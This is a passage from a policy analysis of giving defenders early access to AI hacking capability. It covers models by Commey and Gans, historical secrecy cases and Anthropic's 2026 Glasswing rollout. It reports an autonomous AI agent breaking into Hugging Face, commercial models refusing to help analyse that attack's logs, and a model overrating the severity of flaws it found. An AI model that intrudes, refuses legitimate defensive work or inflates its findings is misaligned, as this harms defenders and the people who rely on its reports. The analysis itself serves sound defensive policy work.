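where m is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the attackers' substitution rate, t is the length of the window in years, and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A defender takes 1/m years on average. The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

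| Average time to deploy protection | Average time to find a substitute | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 6 months | 60% |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 12 months | 70% |
| 2.4 months (m = 5) | 12.6 months (s = 0.95) | 6 months | 80% |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 5.5 months (s = 2.2) | 6 months | 48% |
| 24 months (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 12 months | 11% |

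The first row uses Commey's baseline rates, and the last is his example of a long window that achieves almost nothing. Even if that window never closed, defenders would win only one time in nine. In the baseline case, doubling defenders' speed helps more than doubling the length of the window. A developer that has already committed to six months might therefore do better to pay engineers to write and install patches than to wait another six months.

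The fourth row sets the attackers' average wait at 5.5 months, the middle of the measured four-to-seven-month lag. This is rough, since a criminal may need more time after an open model appears to get it running and learn to use it. Assuming a constant rate may also make the window look worse than it is, because a rival that needs months to train a model is unlikely to finish in the first week. If the substitute always arrived at exactly 5.5 months, the chance of a head start would be 68% instead of 48%. But repairs also take some minimum time, so the formula is probably too optimistic about very short windows.

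The formula also describes one typical deployment. A hospital outside the programme benefits only if a member maintains the software the hospital runs, and only once the hospital installs the patch. Commey treats defensive reach separately, and in his baseline a defender-first programme has 48% of the reach of an open release, while controlled access has 18%.

### Which policy wins depends on the assumed ranges

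Commey compares all four policies using a version of the model in which large capability gaps do disproportionate harm. At the baseline, a window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067 on his scale of social welfare, where higher is better. Immediate publication with safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and publication with few restrictions −1.955. He advises against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

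Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8%. He chose the input ranges to illustrate how the model works and estimated none of them from data, so these percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges, and in 32.3% when he widened them, nearly as often as publishing with safeguards.

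Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. How quickly sophisticated attackers could get a substitute mattered less. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter of that range and 12.9% in the fastest. As the value of having many independent defenders increased, the share of cases in which publication with safeguards was best rose from 26.8% to 60.4%. Supporters of open release therefore need to show not only that hostile states will soon have the capability, but also that volunteers, small firms and hospitals would do a lot of useful defensive work with the weights, and that casual misuse would be limited.

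Safeguards that experts can remove still have some value in this model because they deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them. In Commey's baseline, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%.

In Commey's model, a defender-first window always ends with published weights, which leaves out a realistic option. Anthropic's window ended with filtered hosted access for everyone. That reaches many more people than controlled access usually does, and the developer can still withdraw it. If Commey had included it as a fifth policy, it would probably have ranked first in some of the cases where his windows or open releases do.

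### Attackers who expect repairs

The models so far assume that defenders use their head start. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers what gives them a reason to. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs what it finds, and the attacker needs only one flaw to cause a breach. A defensive window gives the bank time to search before the attacker can begin. Liability, meaning how much of the harm from a breach the bank is held responsible for, determines how hard it searches.

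Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, even when there is a window. Full liability would make the bank take full account of everyone's losses, so it would work harder to repair its flaws. But an attacker who expects quick repairs has a reason to hurry, and this can cancel much of what the bank's extra effort achieves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach would cost 100. If a bank spends 10 on defence, the chance of a breach is 50% and the total expected cost is 60. Full liability makes the bank spend 25. If the attacker carried on as before, the chance of a breach would fall to 30% and the total to 55. If the attacker speeds up, the chance might fall only to 40%, and the total would rise to 65. The extra 15 in spending would then make a breach less likely but reduce expected losses by only 10.

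A longer window weakens this effect because the bank does more of its work while the attacker is excluded. Gans concludes that the best level of liability is at least as high with a longer window as with a shorter one. In his main case, where the bank starts with little exposure, full liability is best if the window is long enough. But a long window also delays everyone else's use of the model, so a shorter window with partial liability can be better overall.

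When a policymaker chooses liability and timing together, the best choice can be withholding, staged access or immediate release. The table illustrates only the timing choice, again with invented numbers. Expected harm is 60 with immediate release, 35 after a three-month window, 25 after a six-month window, and 5 if the developer never releases the model. The public also loses some benefit for each month without general access, up to 24 months. Each entry is the total loss from both sources, and the lowest in each row is the best choice.

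| Public value of one month's access | Release now | 3-month window | 6-month window | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 36.5 | 28 | **17** |
| 2 | 60 | 41 | **37** | 53 |
| 5 | 60 | **50** | 55 | 125 |
| 10 | **60** | 65 | 85 | 245 |

As general access becomes more valuable, the best policy shifts from withholding the capability to giving defenders a long head start, then a short one, and finally to immediate release. Gans finds that this greater value can justify weaker liability as well as a shorter head start.

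He also finds that when AI makes both the bank and the attacker better at searching, staged access becomes the best choice in more situations, but the best window does not necessarily get longer. This fits the single-flaw tests by Landolt and colleagues, where the median best window was 25 weeks for the step from GPT-4o to its successor o4-mini and 12 weeks for the step to Mythos Preview. The window can shrink because faster defenders need less time, even though the attackers they face are faster too.

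Who pays for a breach can matter as much as the amount. In a later paper, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), Gans models what happens when the AI provider is liable instead of the victim. Compensation from the provider weakens the victim's reason to defend itself and raises attackers' profits. He finds that a monopoly provider whose service is worth having should sometimes bear part of the harm but never all of it. A developer that promised to compensate everyone harmed during or after a defender-first window could therefore reduce the defensive effort the window was meant to encourage.

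### Where the three models part ways

| | Landolt and colleagues | Commey | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers during the window | They search with the previous generation of model. | They may find a substitute at any time. | They cannot start until it closes. |
| Defenders | One defender looks after all the software. | A selected group covers part of the software. | One bank looks after its own software. |
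| Speed of repair | It depends on success at each step and on slow installation. | It follows an assumed average. | It depends on the bank's effort, and so on liability. |
| How the window ends | Attackers get the same model. | The developer publishes the weights with safeguards. | Access becomes broader. |

In all three models, a temporary window can be better than both immediate release and permanent withholding. Similarly, the best deadline for a software vendor in Arora's model lies between publishing at once and never publishing. In the three models, the value of waiting also depends on what defenders get done in the meantime.

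The largest disagreement is about whether attackers can find substitutes for the withheld capability. Landolt and colleagues can recommend almost six months of exclusive access for defenders partly because their model assumes that nothing happens outside the developer's control. In Commey's model, defenders' chance of a head start falls towards zero as attackers find alternatives faster. Commey's assumption fits the evidence on AI hacking skills in 2026 much better.

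A defender-first window can be worth keeping open even after some attackers find a substitute. In Commey's model, the baseline window lasts 1.72 years, although sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 13 months on average. The developer keeps waiting because the window also holds back opportunistic attackers and delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights. If the developer planned to end the window with a well-guarded hosted release instead, it would have less reason to wait once sophisticated attackers had caught up.

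Slow repair justifies a longer period of early access only if defenders can still finish before a substitute arrives. Otherwise, the developer would do better to help them repair faster. Landolt and colleagues found that the defender's success at testing and writing patches affected attacks and welfare more than any of the attacker's skills did, which is a further reason to spend money on the slowest part of the defence.

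Gans's concern that attackers will hurry applies most clearly when they already have some way to search for flaws. Attackers who see a defender-first programme announced learn that many of the flaws they hold will soon be worthless, so they may use them at once. Neither of the other two models fully captures this. Landolt's attacker does respond to the defender's progress, but attacking uses none of its resources, so it has no reason to save them for later.

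### What nobody has measured

None of these models can yet tell a developer how many weeks to wait. Commey lists six quantities that his needs and that nobody has measured:

1. how long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long it takes different kinds of defenders to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access to a model into tested, working protection, including how much this varies;
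4. how many attackers would act only because of an easy public release, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra protection a wider group of defenders would produce, and whether it is cheaper to turn the capability into attack or into protection;
6. how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive material on their own systems.

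Applying Landolt's model would also require the weekly cost of delay and actual success rates in place of the panel's guesses. Applying Gans's would require knowing how much harder firms search when they are liable, and how much attackers speed up in response.

The first item in the formula is the time until a particular attacker can use the capability. The measured lag between open and closed models cannot replace it, because that lag compares only release dates and test scores. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators (specialised chips) to run Kimi K3, so some groups that can download the weights cannot run them. Other groups may have stolen or rented access to a better model long before an open one appeared.

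There is more evidence on the third item, but it is mixed. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with early access through Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This suggests that finding many more flaws need not slow down fixes at large, well-staffed vendors. But Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

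Installation looks much slower. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), 60% to 70% of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting remain open after seven days, regardless of the organisation. Security teams dealt with each flaw they reached about as quickly as before, but they reached a smaller share of the total. A deployment rate based only on the flaws that teams fixed would therefore be too high. Commey's formula also keeps m constant, but m may fall as AI finds more flaws.

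All three models also assume that a finished repair works. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and repaired vulnerable software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of them, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials, and a human maintainer might have written better patches. Repairs failed less often in a narrower check, where at least one other tested exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%) after a repair had stopped the original exploit. If one repair in five failed this way, the 60% chance of a head start in Commey's baseline case would drop to about 48%.

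There is one well-documented incident for the sixth item. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Commey cautions that nobody has measured how common such refusals are or how long it takes to get them lifted.

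## What did earlier decisions to withhold research achieve?

The models of early access depend on quantities that nobody has measured, but people have withheld dangerous research before, and their records show whether it stayed secret and how they used the delay. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, so its effect remains somewhat uncertain in every case.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

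In early 1939, physicists wanted to know whether a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. If it releases enough, those neutrons can split more nuclei, starting a chain reaction that could power an electricity plant or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared such a chain reaction for years. In 1935, he had proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

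Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris on 2 February 1939 that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission, and that he would cable if they agreed on any steps. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

By then, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had found the same thing. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing them. Fermi disliked this because he thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority.

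On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate.

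Joliot refused within about a week. He believed in open science. His team also expected others to publish first if it held back, and it could then lose funding it needed for work on nuclear power. The proposal seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia, rather than from Fermi or another leading scientist. A mistaken press release had convinced the French that the Americans had already announced the main result. They also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

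The Columbia group then stopped withholding its papers, after only a few weeks. On 22 April, the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and warned their governments, and both countries started official research.

American physicists tried again to withhold fission research in 1940, with more success. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. In June, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. Within weeks, the committee was holding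 back every sensitive American paper, without government involvement. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, which dealt with one of Joliot's objections.

Louis Turner of Princeton had agreed to withhold his prediction that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. But the censorship came too late to stop a paper from Berkeley, which the *Physical Review* printed on 15 June. It reported an experiment that showed the first step of the same process. The Berkeley researchers had not seen the connection with fission.

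Withholding the carbon measurement probably mattered most. Later in 1940, German physicists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is plausible, but nobody knows whether the Germans would have trusted an American number over their own, or whether a working reactor would have led them to a bomb before 1945. The secrecy also misled allies. French physicists who had escaped to England were committed to deuterium too, and the British followed them in regarding carbon as an unlikely choice.

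Secrecy about fission research also alerted a Soviet physicist to it. In 1940, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, describes the paper as of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, so Flerov and Petrzhak could expect a response. By early 1942, Flerov had noticed that nobody had replied and that American and British journals no longer carried work on fission. He inferred that the research had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so it is unclear how much his letter mattered.

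### Secret patents, 1940 to 1945

In July 1940, the US Congress authorized the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors under an order could not disclose the invention, obtain a patent on it or appeal, and from 1941 they could go to prison for disobeying. During the war, the office issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 applications, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. The orders delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed those filed in 1945.

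Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden ending to study how secrecy affects later invention. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and counted how often later patents cited those that became patents. Secret patents received over one and a half times as many citations as typical ones, but this comparison is misleading as a measure of secrecy's effect because officials chose the more important inventions.

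He therefore compared secret patents with other patents from the same year and technical class, and checked how the gap between them changed from 1940 to 1945. Most of the secrecy orders ended at the same time, so an invention from 1940 had usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. If long secrecy discourages later work, the early secret patents should do worse than the late ones compared with their peers.

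Gross found this pattern among inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. He found no such effect for contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. He also found none in firms' citations of their own patents, which is reassuring because firms knew about their own inventions despite the secrecy. The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones and then faded, so inventors seem to have built on the secret work late rather than forgotten it.

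Firms with a larger share of secret patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without research contracts. The secrecy orders also kept some products off the market. In its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, the chemical company Du Pont listed almost none of the new substances and processes named in secret patents, compared with about 10% of those named in ordinary patents.

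To test whether the secrecy held, Gross traced words that first appeared in the patent record in the titles of secret patents. Their use in other patents and in books jumped only in 1945, when the orders ended. The inventions evidently stayed out of public print, though this is little evidence of whether spies learned of them. Nobody can tell how much the enemy would have gained from reading them, so the study measures the harms of secrecy much better than its benefits. Some of the firms that stopped patenting may also have kept inventing in private.

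### H5N1 influenza, 2011 to 2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among humans. In December 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

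The recommendation to omit details of the two H5N1 studies was not binding. People involved called it a first, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that, before the recommendation, Fouchier had announced his result at a conference and called the virus probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. Omitting the details could therefore help keep the methods secret, but it could not hide the fact that such a virus was possible.

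The journals never published the shortened papers. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication after a meeting at the World Health Organization. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board reversed itself in March, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the dispute delayed the details by about half a year at most.

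New information was one reason for the reversal. MDedge reported that Fouchier had told a meeting in February that his virus spread less easily and caused less disease than early press reports had suggested. In *One Study, Two Paths*, the board member Ken Berns gave the more practical reason that there was no good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board had never meant to keep the details from researchers with a legitimate need, so its plan could not work as intended without such a system.

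The scientists also stopped some of the research itself. In January 2012, according to Gerald Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the two teams' leaders and 37 colleagues agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They extended it to a year. During that time, US health officials drafted rules for funding such work and discussed them with researchers at a workshop in December. The rules came out in February 2013, a month after the pause ended, and became the basis for later US policy. One rule required that any virus made in funded work could also arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important rule, because a virus that would never arise naturally threatens people only if it escapes from a laboratory or someone makes it deliberately.

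The pause delayed flu researchers, and the publishing dispute delayed readers who wanted the methods, but there is no evidence that either delayed an attacker. The board's estimate of the risk changed partly because the evidence did, and the absence of an attack since then does not show how likely one was. The blog emptywheel's later claim that the board's fears were entirely unfounded is therefore too strong. It is also impossible to know whether officials would have written similar rules without the pause, though the controversy had shown that none existed.

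### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI wanted time to study each size before releasing the next, and to let the public get used to convincing artificial text.

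OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but nobody with a serious working tool. Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of the original announcement had caused the discussion.

The company also gave four outside institutions access to the larger models for research. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The largest model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. The small gap between the top two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector also caught only about 95% of the largest model's text, and the company had estimated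 in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model more than five times as large. One student who had rebuilt GPT-2 decided not to publish the copy after talking to other researchers, but another group released a similar model, partly to show that it could. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy was no longer workable once OpenAI had described the model and released a small version. By November, other developers had published larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly so that others could study a complete staged release.

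The delay probably affected mostly people who could neither train such a model nor become partners, including hobbyists, small companies and unskilled abusers. A few other developers, including Hugging Face and the Grover team, adopted similar caution. OpenAI also learned something from its partners' research, though they could have done much of it even if OpenAI had withheld nothing from the public.

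The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) joked about the original warning when OpenAI released the final version. A more useful criticism concerned OpenAI's control over who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) pointed out that outside auditors may worry about losing access if they share unflattering results, and suggested that a neutral board choose the auditors.

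OpenAI reported no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse by November 2019, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented any. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. The company also admitted that it could not detect all misuse, and governments and skilled criminals rarely discuss their plans on public forums.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening, 2023 to 2025

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check each order for sequences linked to toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began testing whether AI could defeat these checks. They used protein-design tools to change the sequences of toxins such as ricin while trying to preserve their function, and found that the software missed many of the new versions. They worked only on computers, so they did not show that the altered toxins would be poisonous.

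Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team copied the way security researchers handle zero-day flaws in software. For ten months, it worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop patches for the screening software, and it published nothing until the patches were widely used. The team could delay public knowledge of the weakness, but it could not restrict access to many of the design tools because they were already open source.

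The team had to tell some people about the problem to repair the software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. A specialist could therefore have rediscovered the problem easily, and it may have stayed secret for as long as it did because few people had thought to look.

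Microsoft lists a first public paper from December 2024, about a year after the work began. The full study appeared in *Science* in October 2025, with the sensitive data and code still restricted. To get them, researchers apply to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and state who they are and what they plan to do. A committee of experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. The most dangerous material is in the most restricted tiers, and the non-profit can release it if the risk falls. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running. The system is close to what the NSABB needed in 2012 but could not find.

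The repairs seem to have worked, at least for now. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched programs a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that it may be hard to use current design tools to make a protein that both functions and evades the patched software. Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the design tools improve, so the patches have provided time to develop a better method.

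Much of this evidence comes from the people who ran the project. Other scientists have to apply before they can check all of it, which is a drawback of the tiered system. Nobody can be sure whether someone else had already found the weakness, or tell how many dangerous orders the patches have prevented.

### Few rivals and a definite use

| Case | Who else could do the work | What the delay was for |
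|---|---|---|
| Neutron counts, 1939 | One other group was running similar experiments. | Keeping results from the dictatorships, with no fixed end |
| Carbon measurement, 1940 | A few national programmes | Keeping an enemy behind during a war |
| Wartime patents | Many firms | Keeping an enemy behind during a war |
| H5N1 details | A small number of specialist laboratories | Keeping a recipe from attackers, with no fixed end |
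| GPT-2 | At least five groups within six months | Studying misuse and letting the public adapt |
| DNA screening | Specialists with widely available tools | Repairing the screening software |

Secrecy appears to have achieved most with the carbon measurement and the DNA-screening flaw. In both cases, the people keeping the secret knew what they needed the time for. Secrecy may also work better when few groups can do the work, as with the carbon measurement, but the cases support this less clearly.

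In 1939, only two groups were measuring how many neutrons uranium fission releases, and secrecy still failed because one of them refused to withhold its results. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group effectively decides for everyone. An agreement is easier to reach among a few rivals, but any one of them can still break it.

The DNA-screening flaw stayed secret even though many specialists could have found it. The team needed to keep it secret for only months, and every DNA company that installed a patch was better protected from then on, even if the flaw later became public. Withholding the carbon result gave protection only while it stayed secret, so the secret had to last for years, and having few capable rivals mattered much more. The number of rivals therefore seems mainly to determine how long a secret can last, but how long it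 needs to last depends on its purpose.

Many firms could have published the wartime inventions but did not, because anyone who disclosed them could be imprisoned. A government can apparently keep a secret among thousands of people, but inventors lose sales and research is delayed as a result.

Keeping technical details secret can offer less protection once people know that a technology works. Physics Today describes nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had taken no part in the atomic bomb project. In the autumn of 1945, after Hiroshima had shown that such a weapon worked, they tried to work out its technical details for themselves. Flerov had inferred that a secret programme existed from much less evidence, namely that physicists had stopped publishing. Breit's committee could keep the carbon figure out of the journals, but it could not hide the lack of publications.

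## What did the restricted releases of 2026 achieve?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair software. This purpose was as definite as the DNA-screening project's, but there was far more to repair and Anthropic's rivals were closer behind. Fortune (2026) had also reported the model's existence in March after a data leak. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and *Claude Mythos 5.2* describe most of what followed.

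| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Who could use the strongest hacking skills |
|---|---|---|
| February | It began searching open-source software for flaws with an early version of Mythos Preview. | Anthropic |
| 7 April | It announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing. | About 50 partners as well |
| 2 June | It expanded Glasswing. | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once each met its security requirements |
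| 9 June | It released Mythos 5 to existing Mythos Preview users and Fable 5 to the public. | The same organisations, because safeguards held Fable 5 back |
| After 9 June | It suspended both new models under a US export-control order and later restored access. | For Mythos 5, nobody at first, then a set of approved US organisations |
| By November | It released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. | Vetted organisations, including security teams that applied through a verification programme |

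Defenders kept their head start in hacking after Fable 5 launched, because the strongest capabilities were still reserved for vetted organisations in November.

Anthropic also had the nine weeks before that launch to work on safeguards. On 2 June, the company wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic had described its June safeguards as conservative to begin with. The company therefore probably settled for blunt filters and planned to refine them.

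### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Glasswing's partners searched their own software, and in the first month they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic has published little about what happened to those flaws, because details of unpatched ones would help attackers. It has published more about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, which Anthropic (2026) dates back to February. Anthropic gave these figures for 22 May:

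| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Of those 1,752, flaws that proved real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those 1,752, flaws confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those 530, flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

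The 90.6% applies only to flaws that the model itself rated serious, so it is weak evidence about the other 16,817. About 175 of the 530 reported flaws went to maintainers on the basis of the model's own rating, because those maintainers had asked for raw findings. The 530 are therefore not simply a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only one in seven of the serious flaws. Most reports were still within their 90-day deadline, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people fixing them were already overloaded.

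The first reason should have mattered less as time passed, and later figures let us check whether it did. Counting all severities, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard text quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

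The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers patched about 23 flaws a week, while Anthropic reported about 149. Some of the unpatched reports are probably false alarms or describe flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. The counts also include flaws found by other Claude models. But these reports seem unlikely to make up most of the backlog.

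### What the critics got right

The security writer Bruce Schneier was one of the first to object. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he pointed out that almost none of the flaws had patches and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not see. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

His first point has held up well. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check whether the finding was altered. But they cannot judge the quality of the findings until the details are published.

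Schneier gave no evidence for his claim about other models, and the best public comparison is evidence against it. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. The comparison is not controlled, because the second search may have used more staff time and computing, and Mozilla had already learned from the first. Still, a twelvefold difference is hard to explain by effort alone.

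Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after Glasswing began. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he reported finding only 202 fixed flaws there, although Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard, and he could not reconcile the two numbers. He also calculated that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of all findings. Most of those findings were candidates that nobody had checked or reported, so the low percentage is less damning than it looks.

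His figures on severity are more troubling. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The outside firms found a similar exaggeration in their May checks. If Glasswing's partners relied on the model's own ratings, several thousand of the 10,000 flaws they counted as serious may be less serious.

Garrity doubted Anthropic's figure for the share of findings that are real, partly because the ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed. He also cited Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl and received five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, and the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counts a flaw as real if a security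 firm can confirm it, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

Eighteen of the flaws in the ledger already had patches when Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck described a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. So Anthropic's slow reporting wasted some effort. These cases also show that other people, perhaps including attackers, can find the same flaws without Mythos Preview.

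### Did the time become protection?

The clearest success was at Mozilla, which employed people to write the patches and had a browser that can update itself. Other large companies also patched faster. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These fixes protect the people who install them, including many who never had access to the model.

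Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a harder time. They were already sorting through a large number of poor AI-written bug reports. Several told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but in May that average could include only flaws already patched, so it probably understated repair times. As of November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 reports.

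Anthropic's customers, by contrast, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in the three weeks after the company launched Claude Security. Those flaws may have been easier to fix than the open-source ones, but the result suggests that having someone responsible for the repair mattered more than having the strongest model. Anthropic could probably have improved security more by paying for another hundred maintainers than by finding another ten thousand suspected flaws. It did begin to support a programme that helps maintainers sort reports, and in June it said it would steadily shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them.

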